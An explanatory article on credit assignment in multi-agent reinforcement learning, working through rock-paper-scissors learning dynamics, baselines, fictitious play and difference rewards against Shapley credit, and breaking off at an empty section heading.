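# Credit assignment in multi-agent reinforcement learning: why the same action earns different rewards depending on what others do

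## How another player's choice changes the reward for an action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that rates the outcome. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed, and is usually a neural network. An episode is one run of the task, and the return is the total reward the agent collects during it, often with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

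In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in one environment, and each agent's co-players may be teammates or opponents. Credit assignment means working out which choices deserve the credit or blame for a reward, which is hard even for a single agent. Co-players make it harder because the outcome of an agent's action also depends on what they do, so the same action can earn different rewards. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) lists this dependence among the main challenges of the field.

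Policy-gradient methods train an agent by making actions that led to high returns more likely. Murphy (2025) describes the oldest version, REINFORCE, in *Reinforcement Learning*. The agent plays an episode with its current policy. For each action it took, the algorithm adds up the rewards that followed, then shifts the network's weights to make the action more probable if the sum is positive and less probable if it is negative. A larger sum gives a larger shift. REINFORCE does not separate an action's effect from other causes of a high return, so a poor action that coincided with a high return is reinforced as much as a good one. The method relies on averaging over many episodes to reduce the effect of such coincidences.

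### Rewards set by the joint action

The usual formal model for several learners is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. Littman proposed it in 1994, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, as a replacement for the single-agent model. It has a set of states and a set of actions for each agent. The current state and the joint action, which is the list of actions that all the agents take at one step, determine the probabilities of the next state. Each agent also has its own reward function, which takes the same inputs. With two players, the first player's reward has the form r(s, a, b), where s is the state, a is the player's own action and b is the co-player's action, so s and a alone do not determine the reward.

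Rock-paper-scissors is about the smallest game that shows this. It has one state and one move, and it is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. The agent's rewards are:

| Agent plays | Co-player: rock | Co-player: paper | Co-player: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Each row contains a win, a loss and a draw, so no action is good or bad in itself. An action acquires an average value only against a particular co-player. Take an opponent who plays rock 60% of the time, a case Murphy also uses, and suppose that paper and scissors share the rest equally. Paper then earns

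0.6 × (+1) + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = +0.4

per game on average, while rock earns 0 and scissors −0.4. Now let the opponent shift to rock 20%, paper 60%, scissors 20%. Paper's average drops to 0.2 × (+1) + 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0, and scissors, the worst choice a moment ago, earns +0.4. The rules are the same and so is the agent. Only the opponent's habits have changed.

The effect is just as strong in games with many steps. Littman trained agents on a toy version of soccer, played on a four-by-five grid, in which two players move at once and score by carrying the ball into a goal. One agent learned by ordinary single-agent Q-learning (a method that estimates the return of each action in each state) against an opponent that moved at random. Its final policy won 99.4% of completed games against the random player and 26.1% against a simple hand-written one. Littman then froze the policy and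 trained a challenger to beat it, and it won no games against that challenger. A second agent, trained against another Q-learner, won 76.3% against the hand-written player, but Littman attributed this to luck because its defence happened to suit that opponent. It also won no games against its own challenger. A high return in training may therefore depend as much on the training opponent as on the policy.

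### From noise to a moving target

An agent that ignores its co-players can still learn something, provided they stand still. If the co-player picks each action b with a fixed probability σ(b), the average reward for the agent's action a is

r̄(a) = sum over b of σ(b) × r(a, b),

and this is a fixed number. From the agent's side the co-player is then no different from a die. Against the opponent who favours rock, paper wins, draws and loses with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. A single game says little about paper. After 100 games the uncertainty in the average is down to about 0.08, and the advantage of paper is plain. This is what it means to treat co-players as noise: the reward scatters, but around a point that does not move, and patience is enough.

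Patience is no longer enough once the co-player also learns, because the probabilities σ(b) change during training and r̄(a) changes with them. This is called non-stationarity. Maisonhaute and colleagues define an environment as stationary if the same action in the same state always brings the same reward and the rules for moving between states stay constant. A Markov game can meet this definition for joint actions but not for a single agent's actions. Murphy's corresponding sum for the transitions between states includes the co-players' policies, so the environment an agent faces changes as those policies change, even though the underlying game stays the same.

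Old data then misleads the agent. Suppose it tries each action 100 times against the rock-heavy opponent and 100 times against the paper-heavy one. Its pooled rewards will average about +0.2 for paper, 0 for scissors and −0.2 for rock. This ranks paper first, even though scissors is the better choice against the current, paper-heavy opponent, and +0.2 is not paper's expected reward against either opponent. More games from the first period would reinforce the ranking without correcting it.

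The agent's own learning also contributes to the drift by changing how its opponent plays. If the agent learns to favour paper, its opponent gets more reward from scissors and learns to play it more often. Against an opponent who plays scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each, paper earns −0.4 on average. Two learners can keep cycling through rock, paper and scissors in this way without either getting better.

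When agents learn independently, the chance that an update points in the right direction falls exponentially as the number of agents grows, according to a finding by Ryan Lowe and co-workers cited in *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2019).

### Which agent, which moment, which level

Three separate questions hide inside "what earned this reward?", and a method that answers one of them may do nothing for the other two.

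When a team shares a reward, each member receives the same amount whether it helped, did nothing or got in the way, so the reward alone is not enough to tell which agent was responsible. The same problem arises with opponents, since an agent may win more because its opponent blundered than because of anything it did.

A reward often arrives long after the action that caused it. A chess player who loses on move 40 may have made the decisive mistake on move 12, but the player cannot identify that move from the final result alone. This problem is called temporal credit assignment, and it arises even when an agent has no co-players.

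A strategy is a course of play chosen in response to others, and execution is the sequence of basic actions that carries it out. A chess player who attacks on the king's side and loses may have chosen the wrong plan or played the right plan badly. Identifying the losing move does not show which mistake the player made. A policy that maps observations directly to basic actions has no separate place to record whether the strategy or the execution was at fault.

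Research has mostly focused on which agent and which moment should get credit for a reward. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (2025) groups the methods into two families, structural (which agent) and temporal (which moment), and lists what both usually assume: a fixed set of agents, a stable mapping from actions to rewards, and an environment in which tasks, rewards and interactions do not change during an episode. Training compares thousands of episodes, so even if the other agents' behavior is fixed within each one, the environment still changes across training if they learn between episodes.

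Work on language models has begun to consider whether credit belongs to strategy or execution. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) reviews ways of dividing credit across time and across agents, and singles out one method, HICRA, that distinguishes planning steps from procedural ones. HICRA comes from training single models to reason, so the review offers it as an idea that might transfer. In teams of language models, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), credit also has to pass through roles, messages, tool calls and the coordinating model's decision whether to create another agent. That decision is strategy and the new agent's work is execution, so a bad final result doesn't show which was at fault, as in the lost chess game.

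### What a baseline removes and what it leaves

Raw returns are a crude learning signal. If every outcome in a game gives between 20 and 80 points, plain REINFORCE raises the probability of whatever action the agent took, and it learns only because it raises some actions more than others. The standard fix is to subtract a reference value, called a baseline, from the return and learn from the difference. This difference is the action's advantage, which measures how much better the action did than the baseline. The baseline often comes from a critic, a learned estimate of expected return that is used to judge actions during training but is not needed during play.

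Subtracting a baseline does not bias the learning as long as the baseline does not depend on the action being judged. The probabilities of the agent's actions always sum to one, so a constant bonus for every action cannot raise them all, and its effects on them cancel on average. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba et al., 2021) uses the fact that the same argument holds for a baseline that depends on the co-players' actions. A counterfactual baseline is the average reward the agent would have earned against the action the co-player actually took, which can be looked up during training.

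How much that helps depends on the game, and a simple piece of algebra shows why. For two given policies, let m be the average reward. Any single reward then splits into four parts:

r(a, b) = m + own(a) + other(b) + joint(a, b)

Here own(a) is the average reward for a, taken over the co-player's actions, minus m. The term other(b) is the average reward against b, taken over the agent's own actions, minus m. The interaction, joint(a, b), is what remains of the reward after subtracting m, own(a) and other(b), and it depends on the combination of the two actions.

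Social psychologists have long used a version of this split. *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* follows Kelley and Thibaut's interdependence theory in applying it to a game where two players each choose X or Y. Choosing Y instead of X raises a player's own average outcome by 20 points, from 40 to 60. When the other player chooses Y instead of X, that average falls by 40 points, from 70 to 30. The interaction is zero, meaning the effect of each player's choice doesn't depend on what the other chooses. These figures imply that each player gets 60 if both choose X and 40 if both choose Y. If they choose differently, the player who chose Y gets 80 and the one who chose X gets 20.

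Suppose both players choose X or Y with equal probability. If the co-player chose X, the agent's average reward is 70, and subtracting it turns the possible rewards of 60 and 80 into −10 and +10. If the co-player chose Y, the average is 30, and subtracting it turns 20 and 40 into −10 and +10. The agent now gets −10 for X and +10 for Y whatever the co-player chooses, and the variance of the signal falls by 80%.

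In general, averaging the reward over the agent's own actions, with the co-player's action b held fixed, gives m + other(b), the constant plus the co-player's separate effect. Subtracting this baseline leaves own(a) + joint(a, b). The interaction term joint(a, b) remains because subtracting the same number from every entry in a column of the payoff table doesn't change the differences within that column.

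Rock-paper-scissors is the opposite extreme. If both players choose uniformly at random, every row of the table averages zero and so does every column. So m, own(a) and other(b) are all zero, and joint(a, b) is the entire reward. The baseline comes to 0 whatever the co-player did, and subtracting it changes nothing. Even against the opponent who plays rock 60% of the time, interaction makes up most of the variance:

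| Game and policies | Own effect | Co-player's effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| X/Y game, both players uniform | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Rock-paper-scissors, agent uniform, opponent 60% rock | 16% | 0% | 84% |
| Rock-paper-scissors, both players uniform | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A different kind of critic could in principle remove the interaction as well. It would estimate r̄(a), the average reward for the agent's own action over everything the co-player might do, rather than score the pair of actions that occurred. Kuba and colleagues compare policy updates built on these two kinds of critic. They prove that the extra variance from using the joint critic has an upper bound proportional to the number of other agents, and that adding a counterfactual baseline gives a bound that does not depend on that number. Their proofs assume that both critics are exact. A real critic has to learn r̄(a)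 from the same scattered rewards, which moves the noise from the policy's updates into the critic's, and its estimate goes out of date whenever the co-player's policy changes.

The interaction term is noise only to an agent that cannot tell what its co-player is about to do. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that could see rock coming would play paper and earn +1 every time, so the interaction term would be the most useful part of its reward. How much of this term an agent can use depends on concealed information, which is anything its co-players see or hold that it cannot observe while playing.

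## Two learners playing rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy is a single action, and an agent that chooses rock cannot execute it badly. Learners still cycle among the three actions, so the game shows how much cycling the payoffs and the learning rule can produce on their own.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one Nash equilibrium, where both players choose each action with probability 1/3. Every action then earns 0 on average, so neither player can do better by switching.

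### The update and the first lap

Multiplicative weights is a standard rule for learning from repeated play, and Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, analyse it as one member of a larger family. Let p(a) be the probability that the agent plays action a, with r̄(a) again its average reward against the co-player's current policy. At each step the agent sets

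new p(a) = p(a) × exp(η × r̄(a)) / Z,

where η is the step size and Z is the sum of the numerators over all three actions, which keeps the probabilities adding up to one. Actions that do well against the present opponent gain probability and the others lose it.

Subtracting a baseline has no effect on this rule, because lowering every r̄(a) by the same amount multiplies all three numerators by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by Z. The rule is close to the policy gradients of the last section. If a policy stores one score per action and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, then near uniform play REINFORCE's step is, on average, in the same direction but a third as large.

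Self-play means training an agent against current or past copies of itself. In the simplest version the opponent is always an exact copy of the current policy. Start with rock at 0.5, paper at 0.25 and scissors at 0.25, and set η = 1. Rock meets scissors and paper equally often, so it earns 0. Paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and scissors earns 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. The numerators are 0.5, 0.25 × e^0.25 ≈ 0.321 and 0.25 × e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.195. They add up to 1.016, and dividing by that gives the policy (0.492, 0.316, 0.192). Repeating the calculation gives:

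| Step | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Distance from uniform, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.057 |
| 1 | 0.492 | 0.316 | 0.192 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.418 | 0.157 | 0.094 |
| 3 | 0.318 | 0.530 | 0.152 | 0.123 |
| 4 | 0.211 | 0.607 | 0.182 | 0.155 |
| 6 | 0.091 | 0.510 | 0.400 | 0.232 |
| 9 | 0.142 | 0.103 | 0.755 | 0.403 |
| 12 | 0.663 | 0.027 | 0.310 | 0.634 |
| 14 | 0.869 | 0.065 | 0.066 | 0.763 |

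The last column measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. Here it is

D = −ln 3 − (1/3) × (ln p(rock) + ln p(paper) + ln p(scissors)).

D is 0 at uniform play and grows without limit as any of the probabilities approaches zero.

The probability of playing paper peaks at 61%, then scissors at 76%, then rock at 87%. At step 14 the policy favors rock, with paper and scissors equally likely, as it did at step 0, but the preference for rock is much stronger. An opponent who always plays paper would earn 0.25 per game against the policy at step 0 and 0.80 at step 14. The agent's own rewards don't reflect this change, because an agent that plays an exact copy of itself averages 0 at every step.

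### Why continuous learning orbits

As the steps become very small and very frequent, the update approaches a differential equation that biologists call the replicator dynamics, in which ln p(a) changes at a rate equal to r̄(a) minus the agent's average reward. In self-play the average reward is 0. The three values of r̄(a) also add up to 0, because each column of the payoff table does. The sum of the three logarithms therefore stays constant, and so does D.

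With the starting policy above, the product of the three probabilities therefore stays at 1/32. Each action's probability swings between 0.19 and 0.50 for as long as learning continues, and the agent never gets closer to equilibrium.

With two separate learners, the sum of their distances from uniform play stays constant. The learner that is currently winning moves away from uniform play at a rate equal to its average reward, and the other moves towards it at the same rate. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove a general version of this for every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all the actions. Their proof covers a family of learning rules called Follow the Regularized Leader, which includes multiplicative weights and a form of gradient descent, each with its own measure of distance. From almost every starting point, play returns infinitely often to points arbitrarily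 close to where it began.

### Why discrete steps spiral outward

A computer program takes steps of finite size, and the table shows D rising at every step. In self-play the rise is exactly ln Z. Since exp(u) is always at least 1 + u, Z is at least 1 plus η times the agent's average reward. That average is 0, so Z is never below 1, and it equals 1 only at uniform play. At the first step Z was 1.016, so D rose by ln 1.016 ≈ 0.016.

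Near uniform play the growth has a simple formula. Write each probability as one third plus a small deviation, d(rock), d(paper) and d(scissors), with the three deviations adding up to zero. Then

- r̄(rock) = d(scissors) − d(paper), r̄(paper) = d(rock) − d(scissors) and r̄(scissors) = d(paper) − d(rock);
- to a first approximation, the update adds (η/3) × r̄(a) to each d(a).

Treat the deviations as an arrow d and the three rewards as an arrow r̄. Multiplying the two arrows entry by entry and adding up gives 0, because every product appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The step is therefore at right angles to d. The squared length of r̄ is the sum of the squared differences between the deviations, which comes to 3|d|² when they add up to zero. By Pythagoras,

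|new d|² = |d|² + (η²/9) × 3|d|² = |d|² × (1 + η²/3).

Each step thus multiplies the distance from uniform play by √(1 + η²/3). The continuous learner follows a circle, while the discrete learner takes a straight step along the tangent and ends up slightly outside the circle. Two separate learners with the same step size give the same factor if their distances are combined by adding the squares.

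Near uniform play, D is about 1.5 × |d|², so with η = 1 the formula implies that D should grow by a factor of 4/3 ≈ 1.33 per step. This fits the table, where D grew by factors of 1.28, 1.31 and 1.31 in the first three steps. Later growth was slower because the policy was too far from uniform for the approximation to hold.

Smaller steps only delay the drift. With η = 0.1, a lap takes about 109 steps and increases the distance by 20%, and with η = 0.01, it takes about 1,090 steps and increases the distance by 1.8%. With steps a tenth the size, the same total drift therefore takes a hundred times as many steps. Shrinking the steps as training goes on slows the drift further and may stop it, but the factor never falls below 1, so the distance never shrinks.

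This agrees with *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018), which proves that the divergence from a fully mixed equilibrium does not fall and that play moves towards the boundary, where some actions have probability zero. The result also covers players with different or shrinking step sizes and other rules in the same family. It does not contradict the conservation law of Mertikopoulos and colleagues, which holds for continuous time.

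Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently reached the same conclusion and bounded the drift. For small η, each step increases the combined distance by between 1/4 and 1 times η²V, where V is the variance of the rewards across each player's actions, summed over the players. The calculation above gives a factor of 1/2. Cheung also shows that, in a two-player game with a single, fully mixed equilibrium, a small enough step size prevents any one action from permanently disappearing while all the others remain in use. At least two probabilities repeatedly fall almost to zero and recover.

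All of this assumes that the agent knows r̄(a) exactly. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) reports that learning is no more stable when agents update from randomly sampled play. Their strategies concentrate near deterministic choices, whereas the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors is to play each move with equal probability.

### The average settles and the latest policy does not

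Many textbooks describe these rules as converging to equilibrium in zero-sum games. What converges is the average of all the policies used so far.

In continuous time, this follows because the orbit keeps each probability between 0.19 and 0.50, so ln p(a) can change by at most 0.96. Over a time T, that change equals T times the reward that action a would earn per game against the average policy. No action can therefore earn more than 0.96/T per game against the average policy. As T grows, the average policy must approach uniform, even though the current policy keeps circling at the same distance from uniform play.

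The discrete run shows the same contrast after one lap. The fourteen policies from step 0 to step 13 average to (0.33, 0.29, 0.38). The best response to this average, meaning the policy that earns the most against it, is rock, which earns 0.09 per game. The best response to the policy at step 14 is paper, which earns 0.80 per game.

The general argument uses regret, which is how much more an agent would have earned over T rounds by playing the best single action throughout. In a zero-sum game the two players' earnings cancel, so their total regret divided by T equals the total gain from best responses to the two average policies. If regret grows more slowly than T, that gain shrinks to zero, but the argument covers only the average policies, not the latest ones.

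The usual guarantee also depends on the step size. Cheung explains that an agent that knows T in advance can choose η so that the gain is at most of order 1/√T. With a fixed η, the standard analysis only guarantees that the average comes to within a distance of order η. A fixed step size is enough in some games. In *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) prove that gradient descent with a large constant step has regret of order √T in a family of games that generalise rock-paper-scissors, provided both players start from the same strategy, and for almost every such strategy.

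### Fictitious play and Shapley's counterexample

The contrast between average and latest policy is sharpest in fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951. In each round, every player chooses the best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions (Moon, 2026, *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*). The latest policy is always a single action, so in rock-paper-scissors it can never be the equilibrium.

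Suppose both players begin with rock and keep their current action when there is a tie. They play rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times, and so on. After 30 runs they have played 1,306 rounds, of which 31% were rock, 33% paper and 36% scissors. The best response to those frequencies earns only 0.023 per round. But the last 87 rounds were all scissors, and an opponent who knew this in advance would have won every one of them.

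Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies approach the set of equilibria in every two-player zero-sum game. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap, meaning the players' combined gain from switching to best responses, always shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds. Wang disproved this in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) with a game of ten actions per player in which the gap shrinks only like t^(−1/3), without relying on a particular tie-breaking rule. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026), Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono built a family of games with no limit on how slow the rate can be. The rate is t^(−1/4) with 20 actions per player and t^(−1/8) with 76.

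Their construction starts from rock-paper-scissors, where runs lengthen steadily and the rate is t^(−1/2). It then repeatedly adds actions that make play repeat earlier stretches of the cycle. Moon shows that when one player has a whole region of equilibria, all using every action, that player's average frequencies can approach the region without ever settling on a point in it.

Outside zero-sum games, the average can fail to reach equilibrium. *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (Shapley, 1964) gives an example in which each player picks 1, 2 or 3. The first player gets a point if the numbers match. The second gets a point if its number is one below the first player's, counting 3 as one below 1. Otherwise, neither player scores. The only equilibrium is for both to choose uniformly at random.

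Under fictitious play, the pair of choices (first player's number first) moves from (1, 1) to (1, 3), (3, 3), (3, 2), (2, 2), (2, 1) and back to (1, 1). Whoever is not scoring eventually switches to the number that scores. The runs grow here too, but by multiplication, with each eventually about 1.466 times as long as the one before.

In rock-paper-scissors, the latest run therefore becomes a smaller and smaller share of the history (87 of 1,306 rounds in the example), so it moves the average less each time. In Shapley's game, the latest run always makes up about 32% of the history, which is enough to keep the average circling the equilibrium without converging to it. Shapley's intuition was that this failure to converge requires both coordination and competition. In his game, both players want to avoid the outcomes where nobody scores, but they compete over who gets the point.

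Even where the average converges, it is awkward to use in deep reinforcement learning. Training produces the latest network, and averaging the weights of old networks does not average their policies. Using the average requires either storing old networks and picking among them at random, or training another network to imitate the mixture. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes that Heinrich and co-workers adapted fictitious play to games with many steps under the name Fictitious Self-Play.

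### Transitive and cyclic parts of a game

Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Many games mix such cycles with ordinary differences in strength. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) shows how to separate the two. Let φ(v, w) be agent v's average result against agent w, so that φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w). A game is transitive if each agent v can be given a rating f(v) such that every result is the difference between two ratings, φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w). A game is cyclic if every agent's results average to zero over the population.

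Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of this kind is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. The rating of an agent is its average result against the population, counting 0 against itself, and the cyclic part is whatever the ratings fail to explain. Take three agents with these results:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
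| B | −0.7 | 0 | +0.7 | 0 |
| C | +0.1 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.2 |

The ratings imply that A should beat B by 0.2, B should beat C by 0.2 and A should beat C by 0.4. Subtracting these from the actual results leaves +0.5, +0.5 and −0.5, which is rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 0.5. The ratings depend on the population. If it contained many more copies of C, B would be rated higher than A.

For opponents from one population, this split is the same one the last section applied to rewards. The constant m is 0, the agent's own effect is f(v), the co-player's effect is −f(w), and the interaction is the cyclic part. So the interaction, which a baseline cannot remove, is also the part of the reward that can make learners circle.

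Self-play works well when the transitive part of a game dominates. In the Elo chess rating system, a player's chance of winning depends on the difference in ratings and levels off when that difference is large. An agent that trains against a much weaker opponent wins almost every game whatever it does, so it learns little from the results. Self-play keeps the opponent at the agent's own level. But it only checks that the new agent beats the previous one and, as Balduzzi and colleagues point out, relies on the assumption that the new agent also beats all the earlier ones.

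That assumption fails in the table. The best response to C is B, the best response to B is A, and the best response to A is C, so self-play cycles forever even though each new agent beats the one before it. If the cyclic part had a strength of 0.3 instead of 0.5, A would beat C by 0.1, and self-play would go from C to B to A and stop. Self-play cycles here only if the strength of the cyclic part exceeds the 0.4 rating difference between A and C.

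The disc game, also from Balduzzi and colleagues, is purely cyclic. An agent is a point in a disc, with coordinates v₁ and v₂, and the result against w is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

This equals the product of the two agents' distances from the centre and the sine of the angle from v to w. An agent at the centre ties with everyone. Any other agent beats opponents up to half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to those up to half a turn clockwise. The best response to an opponent lies on the rim, a quarter turn clockwise from it.

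If self-play starts with an agent at the eastern edge, the best responses that follow are at the southern, western and northern edges, in that order. Each beats the one before it by the largest possible margin. But the northern agent ties with the southern one and loses to the eastern one by the largest possible margin, so the next round of training leads back to the eastern edge.

An agent that learns by small gradient steps behaves like the rock-paper-scissors learner. Against a copy of itself, its gradient is at right angles to its position and has the same length, so each step multiplies its distance from the centre by √(1 + η²). Near uniform play, rock-paper-scissors is the same game up to scale, and the factor is √(1 + η²/3). Three agents spaced evenly around a circle of radius r beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, each winning by about 0.87r². As learning moves the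 agents outward, they win and lose by more, but their average result over the whole disc stays at zero.

Balduzzi and colleagues also tested self-play in Colonel Blotto, where two players each spread 10 coins over three areas and whoever wins more areas wins the game. The final self-play agent did worse than the populations from three methods that train against a collection of earlier agents. Part of that gap comes from comparing one agent with many. When the researchers kept every agent self-play had produced, that population slightly outperformed two of the three alternatives. Self-play had evidently found useful strategies that the final agent alone could not provide. In a second allocation game, keeping all the agents narrowed the gap, but self-play still came last.

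### Changing the payoffs or the learning rule

With different payoffs, the learners can stop circling. For example, if rock-paper-scissors had a fourth action that beat the other three, the only equilibrium would be for both players to choose it every time. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that their learners converge in such a case. More generally, the learners drop the actions that aren't part of any equilibrium and keep moving among the rest.

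Smaller changes, such as giving ties their own payoff, can also matter. Garrido-da-Silva and Castro (2016) study continuous learning in this version of the game in *Cyclic dominance in a two-person Rock-Scissors-Paper game*. If the two players' tie payoffs add up to zero, the game is zero-sum and, to a first approximation, play near the equilibrium circles it without moving closer or farther away. Otherwise, the equilibrium is unstable and play moves out to a cycle among pure actions.

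If a tie gives both players the same small penalty, a single policy learning against its exact copy spirals in to uniform play, because spreading its choices makes ties rarer. Two separate learners that start with even slightly different policies drift away from uniform play, since each does better by avoiding the other's choice. Self-play between identical copies can therefore make learning look stable when it would not be for two independent learners.

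Changing the learning rule while keeping the payoffs can also stop the circling. The learners spiral outward because each reacts to where its opponent was at the last step. An "optimistic" version of multiplicative weights replaces the latest reward with a forecast, equal to twice the latest reward minus the one before. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) proves that the latest policy converges under this rule, as well as the average. In rock-paper-scissors with η = 0.1, each step near uniform play multiplies the distance from it by about 0.998 instead of 1.002, so the optimistic learner spirals inward about as fast as the ordinary one spirals outward.

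The forecast has to make up for the whole delay. *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction* (2025) simulates a weighted rock-paper-scissors in which rewards arrive four steps late. Play converged when the weight on the forecast was 5 or 6 and diverged when it was 3 or 4. A pull towards a reference policy, which a later section covers, also damps the circling.

These remedies are harder to apply when an agent sees only the rewards of the actions it takes, as in most reinforcement learning. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that when players learn independently from such feedback, the latest policy's error after T rounds cannot be guaranteed to shrink faster than T^(−1/4), while the average policy's error can shrink at T^(−1/2). Halving the error then takes at least 16 times as many rounds for the latest policy, compared with 4 times for the average. Learning is difficult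 because the agent's actions earn almost the same reward as an opponent nears equilibrium, which leaves the agent less to learn from.

The learners in this section had no skill to execute and, in most of the calculations, no noise in their rewards. They circled because each action's value depended on the opponent and because the learning rule responded to the opponent's last position. So circling in a game with long episodes is not, by itself, evidence that agents are confusing a bad choice of strategy with bad execution. That confusion can make the problem worse, for instance if a network has to relearn how to carry out a strategy each time it becomes worth playing again. Removing the confusion would avoid the relearning, but the payoffs would still reward switching from rock to paper to scissors.

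## A firefighting team with one shared reward

Teammates who share a reward don't have the conflict that keeps rock-paper-scissors players switching strategies, but the reward doesn't show whose actions earned it. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, built a simulated wildfire to measure how much this matters. The program can save a fire at any moment and replay it from there without one agent's action, using the same random draws for how the flames spread.

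### The task and its reward

The benchmark, called FLARE, is a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Each episode starts with a burning patch of 5 by 5 cells in a random place and lasts up to 100 steps. Eight agents fight the fire: four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft. At every step, each agent picks one of five moves (including staying put) and one of four suppression choices (including none), for a total of 20 possible actions.

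Under the rules, one agent's actions can affect what another is able to do. An aircraft can wet up to nine cells at once, but only if no ground unit is too close, so a crew that walks up to the fire may block a drop. A fireline, a strip cleared to bare soil, must start from the edge of the map or from another fireline, so one crew's line gives the next crew a place to begin. Each agent sees a window of 21 by 21 cells around itself and a coarse summary of the whole fire, but not its teammates' positions or water supplies.

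All eight agents receive the same reward at each step:

r = −(burning added in this step) / (number of cells)

The burn score at the end of an episode is the time each cell spent burning, capped and averaged over the map, so a lower score is better.

### Removing one agent's contribution

The standard way to single out one agent is the difference reward, which Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, credit to Wolpert and Tumer. For agent i it is

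D(i) = r(s, a) − r(s, a with agent i's action replaced by c),

where s is the state, a is the joint action and c is a default action such as doing nothing. The second term doesn't depend on what agent i did, so the agent can raise D(i) only by raising the team's reward. This makes the second term a baseline of the kind the first section described, one that depends on the co-players' actions but not on the agent's own.

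Suppose two firefighters both attack a fire, and the team earns 1 if the fire goes out. If either could have put it out alone, removing one doesn't change the team's reward, so each has a difference reward of 0. If it took both to put it out, removing either one reduces the team's reward to 0, so each has a difference reward of 1. Their difference rewards add up to 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, although the team earned 1 both times.

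Shapley credit always adds up to the right total. Lloyd Shapley, whose counterexample to fictitious play appeared in the last section, proposed it for dividing a group's earnings. Imagine that the team assembles one member at a time, and credit each member with the change in reward when it joins. An agent's Shapley credit is the average of that change over every possible order of joining:

φ(i) = sum over Z of [ |Z|! × (n − |Z| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(Z and i) − f(Z) ]

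In this formula, n is the number of agents, Z ranges over all groups that leave out agent i, |Z| is the size of the group, and f is the reward a group earns by itself. Two firefighters can arrive in two orders. If one is enough to put out the fire, the first to arrive adds 1 and the second adds 0. If the fire needs both, the first adds 0 and the second adds 1. In both cases, each firefighter's average over the two orders is 0.5.

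| | One firefighter is enough | The fire needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Team's reward when both act | 1 | 1 |
| Team's reward when only one acts | 1 | 0 |
| Difference reward for each | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley credit for each | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley split works well for dividing something into shares, such as a bonus, but it can mislead an agent that is deciding what to do. Suppose one firefighter is enough for the first fire, and there is a second fire that one firefighter could put out for a reward of 0.3. The spare firefighter should leave for the second fire, which would raise the team's reward from 1 to 1.3. Leaving would raise the spare firefighter's difference reward from 0 to 0.3 but lower its Shapley credit from 0.5 to 0.3, so an agent that maximized Shapley credit would stay.

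The difference reward has its own weakness because it considers changing only one agent at a time. Both firefighters at the first fire have a difference reward of 0, so both may learn to leave, leaving the fire to burn. Either could then earn 1 by going back, so learning can correct the mistake, but only after the team has lost reward.

Exact Shapley credit also takes more computation than difference rewards. With eight agents, difference rewards take nine simulations, one with the full team and eight that each leave out one member, while exact Shapley credit needs the reward of all 256 possible groups. The Shapley formula can also divide credit over time. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses it this way, treating one agent's successive actions as the "players".

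### Changing only the reward

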